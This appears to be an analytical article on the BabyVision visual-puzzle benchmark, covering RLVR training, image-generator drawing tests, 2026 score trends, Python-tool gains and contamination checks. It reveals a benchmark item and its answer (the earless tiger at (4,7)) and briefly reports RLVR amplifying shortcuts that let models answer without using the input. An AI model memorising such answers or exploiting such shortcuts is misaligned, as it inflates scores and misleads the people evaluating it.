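| Spatial perception | 91 | 15.0% | 20.9% | +5.3 |
| Visual pattern recognition | 51 | 15.0% | 20.9% | +3.0 |
| Full test | 388 | 13.1% | 17.9% | +18.3 |

The overall gain is too large to be chance variation between test runs. Before training, the model's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three test runs. If the trained model's score varied about as much, the standard error of the difference would also be about 1.1 points. The gain is more than four times that. But the result comes from one training run, and a second run might have given a somewhat different gain.

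Scores rose on 16 of the 22 subtypes, stayed the same on two and fell on four. 2D Pattern Completion rose most, from 23.3% to 45.0%, followed by 3D Pattern Completion, up 14.8 points, and Logic Patterns, up 14.3. Rotation Patterns fell by 13.3 points, Connect the Lines by 8.8, Maze by 5.0 and Paper Folding by 2.8.

### How much of the gain was better sight

Most of the improvement came on questions where the solver chooses from a few drawn options. The 12 subtypes of this kind contain 197 questions, and the trained model got 15.7 more of them right per run. It got only 2.7 more right on the other 191 questions.

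The model's score on the 197 questions rose from 17.8% to 25.7%. If all the questions had four options, blind guessing would score 25%, so the model rose from below the guessing rate to about level with it. A thinking model can score below the guessing rate if it runs out of tokens before it answers, or if its reasoning leads it to a tempting wrong option. Training that rewards only a correct final answer discourages both. Some of the gain may therefore have come from more reliable answering rather than better vision. Comparing how often the model failed to answer before and after training would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report those figures.

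Some of the improvement looks like better sight. The 45.0% on 2D Pattern Completion is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although this subtype has only 20 questions and gained the most of all 22. Find the Same, which is not one of the 12 subtypes with answer options, rose from 3.9% to 15.7%, but that is only two more correct answers per run.

### Why visual tracking did not improve

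Chen and colleagues attribute the tracking result to the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that RLVR works mainly by encouraging longer, better-organised written reasoning, and that tracking is the skill "least amenable to verbalization".

Over three runs, the model got 24 of 249 attempts at tracking questions right after training, compared with 27 before. This small drop matters less than the fact that tracking did not improve with the other three categories. If it had gained as much as those categories did together, the model would have solved about five more tracking questions per run.

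The other subtypes fit the explanation poorly. Rotation follows a rule that is easy to state, yet the model's score fell further on Rotation Patterns than on any tracking subtype. That fall is weak evidence that training did harm, because it amounts to four answers out of 30 on ten questions, and the model's score on them had varied widely between runs before training. The falls on Connect the Lines (five answers out of 57) and Maze (three out of 60) are similarly small and no better as evidence.

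The gains fit the explanation less well. Fine-grained discrimination improved the most, even though fine differences are hard to put into words. If training helped only on tasks that words can describe adequately, pattern recognition should have improved the most.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is the form of the answers. None of the 12 subtypes with drawn options belongs to visual tracking, so tracking could not share in the gains on those questions. Outside tracking, questions without drawn options improved by 3.4 points. The change in tracking was still four or five points lower, a difference of only about four questions.

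Some of the remaining gap may come from the vision encoder. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether the encoder's output for one dot on a path contained the colour of the next dot, which a model needs to follow the path. That information was already weak in the encoder's output, and it became weaker when other paths ran nearby. Larger encoders from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 families did little better than smaller ones. Longer written reasoning could not make up for the information lost in the encoder.

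Tracking also gained least from the resizing and cropping in *ResVision*, which involve no training. Averaged over four models, these methods raised fine-grained discrimination from 42.3% to 78.1% and spatial perception from 39.7% to 68.1%, but tracking only from 40.0% to 50.7%. Tracking therefore seems unusually hard to improve, and sharper images are not enough to fix it. This is compatible with the verbalization hypothesis, since the models still reasoned in words, but the results would look the same if the models were simply bad at following one line among several.

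### Later RLVR results

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, obtained larger gains on BabyVision without training on puzzles like those in the test. They started from early versions of two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and compared two sets of training data. The first consisted of mathematics problems, and the second added 6,000 to 8,000 "multi-hop" questions about pictures, in which each step depends on an earlier one.

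In one multi-hop question, the model counts the eyes on a toy sheep, checks the background for text, counts the eyes on a doll, finds a word on a crumpled sheet of paper and counts its letters. It then combines these numbers into one answer. An error at any step usually makes the answer wrong, so the model has to keep going back to the picture. Four people solved each question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which all four agreed.

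| Model | Before RLVR | Mathematics only | Mathematics and multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 15.0% | 21.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 17.0% | 28.6% | 32.2% |

Mathematics training alone added 7 points for the smaller model and nearly 12 for the larger one, compared with 4.8 points from the 1,400 BabyVision-style puzzles. This suggests that RLVR can improve BabyVision scores through general habits, such as checking a result or finishing an answer, as well as through practice on the puzzles themselves. It doesn't prove that mathematics is better training for sight, because both models were much bigger than the one in the January experiment, and the smaller one made about a million attempts in training, four times as many as the January model.

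The multi-hop questions added 14 correct answers for the larger model and three for the smaller, though three answers out of 388 could easily be chance. The stronger evidence for the multi-hop data is that it raised both models' scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks. The BabyVision results are not split by category, so it is unclear whether tracking improved.

Two other projects used RLVR to train perception more directly, with modest positive results, though neither gives a BabyVision score. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate written captions. Qwen3-VL-8B's average perception score was 80.4% with RLVR and 79.2% with supervised training. *VisionFoundry* (2026) used GRPO, with four attempts per question, to train three small models on 10,000 questions about synthetic images. Their scores on vision tests held steady or rose.

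Viveiros and colleagues tested Monet, a model trained to reason partly in visual tokens, on BabyVision's multiple-choice questions, where it scored 36.3%. When they replaced or skipped its visual tokens, the score fell to between 29% and 31%, a drop of about seven to ten questions out of 135. Monet was the only model in their BabyVision check that did worse under every such change, so the tokens may have helped it somewhat.

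RLVR can also raise scores while making a model rely less on what it is shown. *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR* (2026) compared a model's accuracy on questions about videos with and without the video. The gap narrowed during training, so some of the improvement came from answering better without the video. A model has less opportunity to improve this way on BabyVision, but rewarding correct final answers does not by itself train it to use the images.

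### Drawing the answer

Chen and colleagues built BabyVision-Gen because people often solve such puzzles by drawing. A child can trace the path through a maze or circle the odd one out without having to describe the answer in words.

BabyVision-Gen has 280 questions from 21 of the 22 subtypes, leaving out Lines Observation. The model receives the puzzle and an instruction to mark the answer with circles, lines, arrows or text, without changing anything else. For each puzzle, three people agreed on a reference picture showing the correct solution. In a few subtypes, the model still has to answer in symbols, by writing a number or letters on the picture.

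The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the original puzzle, the reference solution and the generated picture, and decides whether the two solutions match. The rules depend on the subtype. In Find the Different, for example, the circle must be on the same item as in the reference. In a maze, the path must follow the same route as in the reference, so a different route that also reached the exit would count as wrong.

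To check the judge, PhD-level annotators marked 280 pictures by Google's Nano Banana Pro. They agreed with the judge on 269 of them, or 96.1%. The judge was slightly stricter, accepting 70 pictures to the annotators' 75. It rejected eight correct solutions and accepted three wrong ones.

Agreement of 96.1% sounds better than it is, because most of the pictures were wrong. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people 73% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, is

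(0.961 − 0.616) / (1 − 0.616) = 0.90,

where 0.616 is the agreement expected by chance. That is still high. The check covers only one generator, though, and the judge might make more mistakes with the drawing styles of others.

### Scores on BabyVision-Gen

Chen and colleagues tested three image generators, running each one three times:

| Puzzles (questions) | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | Qwen-Image-Edit (Alibaba) |
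|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination (128) | 24.5% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Visual tracking (55) | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Mazes only (18) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Connect the Lines only (12) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spatial perception (59) | 13.0% | 12.4% | 7.3% |
| Visual pattern recognition (38) | 22.8% | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| All questions (280) | 18.3% | 9.8% | 4.8% |

Nano Banana Pro's 18.3% does not fit the check on the judge, where the same judge accepted 70 of the model's 280 pictures, or 25.0%. Those pictures cannot have come from any of the three scored runs. With three runs, no single score can be further from the average than √2 times the standard deviation, which was 2.2 points. The best run can therefore have scored at most about

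18.3 + 1.41 × 2.2 = 21.4%.

Either the 280 checked pictures came from another run, perhaps with different settings, or one of the published figures is wrong. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Nano Banana Pro is well ahead of the other two generators with either score, but its true average is less certain than the small standard deviation implies.

In the paper's introduction, Chen and colleagues write that image and video generators show "promising gains" on tasks that are hard for multimodal models, "especially visual tracking and fine-grained discrimination". Their own results do not support this for tracking. The three generators failed all 270 attempts at mazes and Connect the Lines. Nano Banana Pro got 11 tracking answers right in 165 attempts, four on subway maps and seven on filling in numbers or letters. Gemini 3 Pro, answering in words, averaged 38.5% on the same four tracking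 subtypes in the full test. In the results section, Chen and colleagues call tracking "extremely challenging" for the generators.

The claim is easier to defend for fine-grained discrimination. On Find the Different, Nano Banana Pro scored 35.4% by drawing its answers, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.4% and zero by answering in words. Part of that lead could come from circling an item instead of having to count rows and columns. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.3% in words. Across all 21 subtypes, Nano Banana Pro outscored Gemini only on Count 3D Blocks, which has five questions in the drawing version. Chen and colleagues caution that scores on the two tests are not directly comparable because the questions and judging differ, and this applies equally to any claim of gains.

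The introduction also mentions OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, but the paper gives no score for it and includes it only in selected examples. In these, Chen and colleagues see "human-like visual thinking" in the way models draw along a path, but also noticeable errors.

An image generator can get a low drawing score even if it found the answer. It may have found the route through a maze but drawn the line badly or altered the maze in the process. Training can help with the form of the output. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes a version of Nano Banana Pro trained to answer standard computer-vision tasks with pictures, such as marking every object that fits a phrase. It learned the required formats and could still edit images about as well as before.

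### Later image and video generators

Newer image generators still have trouble with drawn puzzles. *GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) gave three of them 2,005 puzzles of 12 kinds, including mazes, small Sudoku grids and matchstick sums. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 40.6 out of 100, Nano Banana 2.0 scored 32.4 and GPT Image 2 scored 29.4. Seedream scored 96.2 on four-by-four Sudoku but only 10.7 on matchsticks, where the model has to move an exact number of sticks and leave the rest alone.

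All three scored between 28 and 34 on mazes, but these scores are weak evidence that the newer generators can solve them. Zhao and colleagues award each maze zero to three marks, so the scores are not directly comparable with the zero on BabyVision-Gen, which gives no partial credit. A generator that earned one mark on every maze and solved none would score 33.3, exactly what Seedream scored on the easiest mazes. The scores also barely fell as the mazes got harder, as one would expect if most of the marks were for partial success.

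The choice of judge had a large effect on the scores. Zhao and colleagues compared three models with human markers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with an average error of 5.7 points. Qwen3-VL was off by 23.6 points, mostly because it scored answers too high. *Wan-R1* (2026) reports a similar case in which a model judge gave a perfect score to a maze video with visible glitches.

Chen and colleagues had hoped that unified models, which both interpret and generate images, would do better. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared several of these, including six that generated a picture before answering, with a base model. On visual tracking, five of the six scored about four or five points below the base model and one matched it. On mazes, two scored higher than the base model and four scored lower.

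Training on mazes has worked much better. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, applied RLVR to a video generator that shows a path moving through a maze. Software checked each path directly and calculated the reward as

reward = connection score × wall score,

where the first measures how well the path joins the start to the goal and the second falls when it crosses walls. Because the two scores are multiplied, a path that runs straight through the walls to the goal earns little.

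Without this training, Sora 2 solved 3.1% of the mazes and Google's Veo 3.1 solved 26.0%. Supervised training on videos of correct solutions brought the team's own model to 66.1%, and RLVR then raised it to 72.2%. Continuing the supervised training instead of switching to RLVR gave 69.0%, so most of the improvement came from the worked examples. The mazes were computer-generated and similar to those in training, so they were easier than BabyVision's varied drawings. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, the trained model still failed more than 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues did show that RLVR can improve path-following when the reward depends on the path itself, whereas the January experiment rewarded only the final answer.

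## How scores rose between February and November 2026

In January, training a small model on similar puzzles added 4.8 points to its BabyVision score. Later general-purpose models improved much more. The best score without tools rose from 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro in January to 60.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro in early 2026, and reportedly to 82.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released in August. Claude Fable 5 reached 90.5% in July when it could write and run Python code on the picture. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly reached 95.4% in October, slightly above the adult average of 94.1%.

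Scores with and without Python are easy to confuse. Alibaba Cloud's February announcement, *Qwen3.5*, lists the new model's BabyVision score as "52.3/43.3" in the same row as Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7. The model scored 52.3% with Python, which Alibaba calls a code interpreter or "CI", and 43.3% without it. Gemini had no such tool in the January tests, so the fair comparison is with 43.3%, which puts Gemini ahead.

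| Published | Model | Developer | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 36.5% | |
| February | Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| February | Qwen3.5-122B | Alibaba | 34.5% | 40.2% |
| February | Qwen3.5-35B | Alibaba | 29.6% | 38.4% |
| February | Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 34.8% | 44.6% |
| Early 2026 | Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | 60.6% | |
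| Early 2026 | SWE-Vision | UniPat AI | | 64.4% |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | | 90.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | | 88.9% |
| July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | | 85.7% |
| July | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | | 83.6% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | | 81.2% |
| August | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 12.6% | |
| August | Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 28.9% | |
| August | Qwen3.7-Plus | Alibaba | 64.7% | 70.4% |
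| August | Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 65.7% | 85.6% |

The dates show when the scores appeared, and some of the models are older. The scores for Kimi K2.5 and the largest Qwen3.5 model come from Alibaba's announcement, and those for the three smaller Qwen3.5 models come from a model card, a page of technical details, by Alibaba's Qwen team. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported the scores for Seed 2.0 Pro and SWE-Vision. It did not say whether Seed 2.0 Pro used tools, but the model probably did not, because Aigazine compared it with a system that writes code. The July scores come from Kimi (2026), the model team at Moonshot AI, and the August scores come from the Qwen team's card for Qwen3.8-27B.

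LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, released in April, but does not specify whether the model used tools. It probably used Python, because Kimi K2.5 had scored 36.5% without tools, and in November Zhan and colleagues measured only 55.1% without tools for K3, which is newer than K2.6.

The evidence is weaker for three other models' results. Qwen3.8-Max reportedly scored 82.0% without tools and 91.3% with Python, Inkling 2 Small 68.6% and 93.7%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 95.4% with Python. These figures, and any conclusions that depend on them, are provisional until the developers' own documentation confirms them. This section has no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or Muse Wonder, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

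### How reliable the July scores are

The July table is the best single comparison of leading models because one developer, Moonshot, published all five scores under the same conditions. Its Kimi team averaged three runs per model at maximum reasoning effort, or "xhigh" for GPT-5.5. Moonshot competes with the other developers, which could bias the comparison, but its own model came third.

Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.6 points, or about six questions. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is better at such puzzles in general, because a score near 90% on 388 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Its 9.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8, about 36 questions, is much stronger evidence. The Kimi team lists Fable 5 "with fallback", meaning another model answers when Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy. Children's puzzles probably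 caused few refusals.

Comparing scores across the two columns can be misleading, as Anthropic's models show. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2% without tools in January, and the Qwen team lists 12.6% for Opus 4.6, both close to what guessing would produce. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 81.2% with Python. Python can't account for the whole 68.6-point difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, because the later model was also better without tools. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, Opus 4.8 scored 86.7% without tools in the Kimi team's table, and Opus 4.6 scored 65.5% in the Qwen team's.

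Different laboratories can also report different scores for the same model. Aigazine lists GPT-5.2 at 86.1% on MathVision and 39.8% on ZeroBench-Sub, a set of simpler questions taken from a very hard visual test. Alibaba's February table lists it at 83.0% and 33.2%. The ZeroBench-Sub scores differ by 6.6 points, so a gap of that size between BabyVision scores from different sources may come from test settings.

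Image size is probably one of the settings that matter most. Zhan and colleagues tested a Qwen 3.8 model and got 47.2% with ordinary images and 70.9% with enlarged ones. The Qwen team's 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B falls between those scores, though the two teams may not have used the same version. The label "without tools" clearly covers different test conditions unless the tester also states how large the images were.

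Outside researchers can check some of these results more easily than others. Anyone can download Qwen3.8-27B, which accepts images, and rerun the test. According to the Qwen team's model card, the downloadable version of the much larger Qwen3.8-Max accepts only text, and only Alibaba's hosted service accepts images. Researchers trying to reproduce that model's reported 82.0% would therefore have to use Alibaba's service, and they may not be able to see its image settings.

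### How SWE-Vision uses a notebook

UniPat AI, one of the two organisations that released BabyVision, also built *SWE-Vision*, a system for solving such puzzles with code. It gives an existing multimodal model a Jupyter notebook, a program that runs Python in short pieces and displays the result of each. According to Aigazine, researchers at Michigan State University also worked on *SWE-Vision*.

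The system works in a loop:

1. The software copies the picture into a folder that the notebook can read. It also sends the picture and the question to the model.
2. The model chooses between two tools. With "execute_code" it submits Python code, and with "finish" it submits its answer.
3. If the model submits code, the notebook runs it inside a container, which keeps it separate from the rest of the computer.
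4. The software returns the results to the model. These can be text, such as a list of measurements, or new images, such as an enlarged corner of the puzzle.
5. The model reads the results and chooses a tool again. The loop ends when it calls "finish" or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The notebook keeps its variables from one round to the next, so a model that has found the edges of a grid can reuse them. The software also saves every step, including the code and images, so a researcher can see how the model got its answer.

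This loop also gives the model new visual tokens, unlike ordinary thinking, because the vision encoder processes each enlarged crop or other image the notebook returns.

### Finding the odd tiger with code

Code can also solve the puzzle with 49 tigers. The following solution is an illustration, not a record of a SWE-Vision run. It needs only PIL, a Python library for opening and editing images, and NumPy, a library for calculating with large tables of numbers. Aigazine reports that SWE-Vision uses both.

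Suppose the picture is 1,400 pixels on a side, with the tigers in seven rows of seven. The model first writes code that converts the picture to grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and cuts it into 49 tiles of 200 by 200 pixels, or 40,000 pixels each.

The code then builds a typical tiger. For each position in the tile, it takes the median of the 49 grey levels found there. Since 48 of the tigers have ears, the median tiger has ears too. The next step is to subtract this median tile M from each tile T and average the size of the differences:

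d = (sum of |T − M| over all pixels) / 40,000.

If the tiles line up perfectly and the missing ears change 600 pixels by 150 grey levels each, the odd tiger gets

d = 600 × 150 / 40,000 = 2.25,

and the other 48 get almost zero.

Real drawings rarely line up so well. If one normal tiger sits a pixel too far to the left, its whole outline will differ from the median. If 2,000 outline pixels each changed by 150 levels, its d would be 7.5, more than three times that of the tiger without ears, and the wrong tile would top the model's list. To fix this, the code can move each tile a few pixels in every direction and keep the smallest d. The shifted tiger's d then drops to nearly zero, while the d of the tiger without ears stays higher because moving the tile can't replace the missing ears.

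The code numbers the tiles from 0 along the rows, and tile 27 has the largest remaining difference. Dividing 27 by 7 gives 3 with a remainder of 6. Because the count starts from zero, the tile is in the fourth row and seventh column, so the answer is (4,7). The model can then display tile 27 next to the median tile, enlarge both, and check that the difference is a pair of ears and not a speck of dirt.

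With this approach, the model doesn't have to detect a tiny difference among 49 figures or count rows and columns by eye, two likely causes of failure. It still has to understand the question, identify the picture as a regular grid, and check for an alignment problem when the first result looks wrong. The method would fail on a page of freely drawn animals that all differ slightly.

### SWE-Vision's score

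SWE-Vision scored 64.4% on BabyVision. UniPat AI's example set-up for SWE-Vision uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 34.4% without tools in January. If the 64.4% also came from GPT-5.2, SWE-Vision's notebook raised the model's score by 30 points, or about 116 more correct answers, with no further training.

Aigazine reports that SWE-Vision improved less on GPT-5.2's scores on other tests, gaining 7.9 points on MathVision and 10.3 on ZeroBench-Sub. GPT-5.2 had less room to improve on MathVision, where it already scored 86.1%. On BabyVision, SWE-Vision was only 3.8 points ahead of Seed 2.0 Pro, a newer model than GPT-5.2 that apparently didn't use a notebook.

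### The same model with and without Python

Six models in the table have scores for both conditions. Subtracting the two scores shows how many points Python added, but a model that already gets most questions right has less to gain. The last column corrects for this by giving the net share of errors that disappeared:

share of errors removed = (score with Python − score without) / (100 − score without).

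| Model | Without tools | With Python | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.3% | 52.3% | 9.0 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 34.5% | 40.2% | 5.7 | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 29.6% | 38.4% | 8.8 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.8% | 44.6% | 9.8 | 15% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | 5.7 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | 19.9 | 58% |

Qwen3.5 models made at most 16% fewer errors with Python than without it, while Qwen3.8-27B made 58% fewer. If the reported scores are correct, Qwen3.8-Max made 52% fewer and Inkling 2 Small made 80% fewer.

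Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B were about four questions apart without tools, but Qwen3.8-27B answered about 59 more questions correctly when both had Python. Solving these puzzles unaided and solving them with code are therefore partly separate skills, and Python helps little if a model uses it at the wrong times or writes the wrong code.

Python helped Qwen3.5-27B more on TIR-Bench, which the Qwen team lists under tool calling. It raised the model's score from 42.3% to 59.8% and removed 30% of its errors, twice the share it removed on BabyVision. In February, then, the model could already use code effectively on some visual tasks but had not yet learned to do so on many of BabyVision's puzzles.

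Developers have since trained models to look at pictures repeatedly while they work. *The Value of Multimodal Models* (2026), a blog post about three August releases, describes how Z.ai prepared data for its GLM model. A model makes something, such as a web page, looks at the result, corrects any mistakes and looks again. Z.ai keeps the whole sequence as training data, so the next model learns to check its work as well as produce it. The post also quotes Meta's statement that the visual gains of its Muse Spark 1.2 model are "most pronounced when the model can use tools". This kind of training could explain why Python helped so much more in August than in February, although neither example is about BabyVision.

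### Where the difficulty lay

Python helps with a puzzle in at least three ways. It can enlarge part of the picture, which helps if the model can't make out the details. It can measure and compare, as with the tigers, which helps if the model sees the details but judges them inaccurately. It can also carry out the whole search. In a maze, code can mark every pixel as wall or open space, then spread outwards from the start, one pixel at a time, until it reaches the exit. The program follows the path, so the model only has to set up the problem and read the result.

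Zhan and colleagues tested Kimi K3 with less powerful aids than Python, so its results give a rough idea of how much each of these matters. All four scores are at maximum reasoning effort.

| What Kimi K3 had | BabyVision score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 55.1% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Enlarged image | 74.1% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Enlarged image and a cropping tool | 80.8% | Zhan and colleagues |
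| Python | 85.7% | Kimi |

Enlarging the image accounts for 19.0 of the 30.6 points between the first score and the last. The cropping tool adds 6.7 points, and the score with Python is another 4.9 points higher. For this model, much of the difficulty seems to have been getting fine detail to the language model in a usable form. Measurement and search by program seem to have mattered less. However, the 4.9-point gap is between results from two teams, and different image settings or judges could explain it. Kimi K3 may also have used Python mainly to crop and enlarge, in which case the gap would not be evidence of much calculation.

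Although code is text, a program can compare two outlines pixel by pixel without the model ever describing them. A high score with Python therefore does not show whether the model would have lost detail by putting those outlines into words, which is the verbalization bottleneck.

In the Kimi team's July table, Python added only 1.6 to 5.3 points on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level exam, but 17 to 23 points on ZeroBench, where models had five attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. MMMU-Pro depends more than BabyVision or ZeroBench on knowledge, which code cannot supply.

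BabyVision is less unusual when compared with other tests that need close measurement. With Python, Qwen3.8-27B made 58% fewer errors on BabyVision, 46% fewer on MathVision and 40% fewer on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. The gain in points was much larger on BabyVision mainly because the model had made more errors there without Python. Looking precisely seems to be a common difficulty in visual tests, and BabyVision requires an unusual amount of it.

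### Which puzzles must have improved

The developers' tables give only overall scores, which leaves open how the models did on each kind of puzzle. The totals do set some limits. If a model's overall score is S and a category has n questions, the lowest possible score in that category is

1 − 388 × (1 − S) / n,

which assumes that every error fell in that one category.

BabyVision has 83 visual tracking questions. Claude Fable 5 missed about 37 questions on the whole test in an average run, so even if all of those were tracking questions, it got at least 56% of the tracking questions right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 43.4% on tracking in January, and the four models in Zhan and colleagues' tests averaged 50.7% even with enlarged images and a cropping tool. So either Python helped Fable 5 with tracking, or Fable 5 was already better at it than those models. If Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 95.4% overall,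 as reported, it got at least 79% of the tracking questions right.

These limits are weak for small subtypes. Fable 5 could have missed all 22 of the Count 3D Blocks questions and still scored 90.5%. Even at 95.4%, a model might get only four of the 22 right, slightly below Gemini's 20.5% in January. That is unlikely, since errors are normally spread over several subtypes. But code helps less with hidden blocks, because a program can measure the visible edges precisely while the model still has to work out what must be behind them.

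### Whether better scores needed a new architecture

Chen and colleagues suggested that progress might require new architectures, such as models that also generate images. We can roughly check this against the later scores by looking for models whose scores rose while their design stayed the same.

Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B are the best pair to compare. Their model cards list the same language-model design: 27 billion parameters, 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers, and the same arrangement of attention layers. The Qwen team also describes Qwen3.8 as a continuation of the Qwen3.5 architecture. Yet the score without tools rose from 34.8% for Qwen3.5-27B in February to 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B in August, a gain of about 120 correct answers.

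Qwen3.6-27B, which the Qwen team released on 22 April, scored only 28.9%, with about 23 fewer correct answers than Qwen3.5-27B. The team had concentrated on coding and practical usefulness in Qwen3.6, which may have weakened its visual skills, or the team may have changed its test settings between February and August. Almost all of the progress at this size came in the less than four months between the release of Qwen3.6-27B and that of Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August.

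Neither card gives details of the vision encoder, and the Qwen team may have changed it or the way the software resizes images. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that larger images alone could produce a gain of about 20 points. Such a change would still be much smaller than the redesign Chen and colleagues proposed. The Qwen team also lists two training stages for both models: pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large general collection of text and images, and post-training, which comes afterwards and includes reinforcement learning. Comparing the models therefore can't show how much each stage contributed to the gain.

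Comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training. The Kimi team describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, which implies that it kept K3's architecture and was not pre-trained again. The extra training was reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If the reported 95.4% is correct, then with both models using Python, K3.1 Pro got about 38 more questions right than K3 and made about two thirds fewer errors.

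That would be good evidence that K3's architecture did not limit it to 85.7%, but poor evidence that K3.1 Pro sees better. The Kimi team reports large improvements in coding, and a model that writes better programs would solve more puzzles even if its vision were no better. Comparing the two models' scores without tools, under the same conditions, would help to separate gains in vision from gains in coding.

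K3 did have a new architecture. The Kimi team changed how the model handles long sequences and added a method called Attention Residuals, which lets a layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. This could in principle help with vision, since researchers have found that useful visual information fades in a model's last layers. But the Kimi team presents the changes as making training more efficient and does not report a separate effect on vision. K3 is also still an ordinary multimodal model in the respects that Chen and colleagues considered important. It takes in text and images and reasons in text. According to the Kimi team's model card, its vision encoder has 401 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth of the model's 2.8 trillion.

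The earlier step from Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.5 is harder to interpret because Alibaba changed so much at once. The best score for an open Qwen model without tools rose from 22.2% to 43.3%. Alibaba Cloud reports using more visual training data, training on text and images together from an early stage, and adopting a new hybrid attention design. It attributes the gains from post-training mainly to greatly expanding reinforcement learning. That is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, since RLVR improved the score of an early version of the largest Qwen3.5 model, but the rest of the improvement could have come from any of the other changes.

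The case for a new architecture is much weaker than it was in January. A 27-billion-parameter model that reasons in text went from answering about a third of the questions correctly to about two thirds, without tools and with no listed change to its language model. The strongest remaining argument for Chen and colleagues' view is that the highest scores depend on Python. A notebook that returns cropped and enlarged pictures keeps visual information available during reasoning, much as they recommended, but it uses software outside the model. The reported 82.0% for Qwen3.8-Max without tools, if confirmed, would put an unaided model about 12 points below the average adult.

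## Whether higher scores mean better sight

A model can score higher on BabyVision without seeing any better. Its training data may have included the puzzles or close copies of them, or it may have received larger images. Model developers also run most of the tests, and some of them employ people who built the benchmark. These factors could make scores rise faster than visual ability, though they probably don't explain the whole rise.

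### Public answers and pictures

Chen and colleagues published the questions and answers in January 2026, so they may be in the training data of any model trained since then. Researchers call this contamination. The pictures came from the open web, where developers could have collected them even earlier.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and solves a share a of the rest. Its score is

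S = m + (1 − m) × a.

Qwen3.5-27B scored 34.8% without tools, and Qwen3.8-27B, with the same language-model design, scored 65.7%. For memorisation to explain the whole increase, the newer model would have to know the answers to

m = (0.657 − 0.348) / (1 − 0.348) = 47% of the questions,

or about 184. A little leakage would matter much less. A model that could honestly solve 85% of the puzzles and had memorised a tenth of them would score 86.5%.

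Other results also count against large-scale memorisation. Qwen3.8-27B answered about 77 more questions correctly when it could run Python, so it had evidently not memorised the answers to those. In the *ResVision* tests, enlarging the pictures added 15 to 24 points to four models' scores without any training, which should not have happened if the models were recognising the puzzles and recalling the answers. Most of the models tested in January also scored under 20%, even though the pictures were on the web.

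None of this rules out contamination of some questions, and the usual check would work badly here because almost all the information in BabyVision is in the images. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a visual benchmark that its makers keep updating, compares a model's confidence on each original question with its confidence on a paraphrase. Higher confidence on the original suggests that the model has memorised the wording. The makers warn that this method mainly detects memorised text and can't single out leaked images.

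A better check would change the pictures. If a researcher mirrored the sheet of 49 tigers, the tiger without ears would move from (4,7) to (4,1). A model that looked would give the new position, and one that remembered would give the old one. With all 388 puzzles altered in some such way, even a modest drop would be visible. If a model's result changed on 10% of the puzzles, the standard error of the difference between its two scores would be about

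√(0.10 / 388) = 1.6 points,

so a fall of five points would be hard to attribute to chance.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for BabyVision. *VRIQ* (2026) did something similar while building its set of IQ-style picture puzzles. It adapted some puzzles from public exam material, changing the shapes, counts, orientation or styling but keeping the underlying rule. It still doesn't claim to have excluded contamination completely.

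Mistakes in BabyVision's answer key could provide another check. A model that sees well should disagree with the key where it is wrong, so agreement there would suggest that the model has memorised the key. Researchers would first need to find the mistakes, and there may be too few for a firm conclusion.

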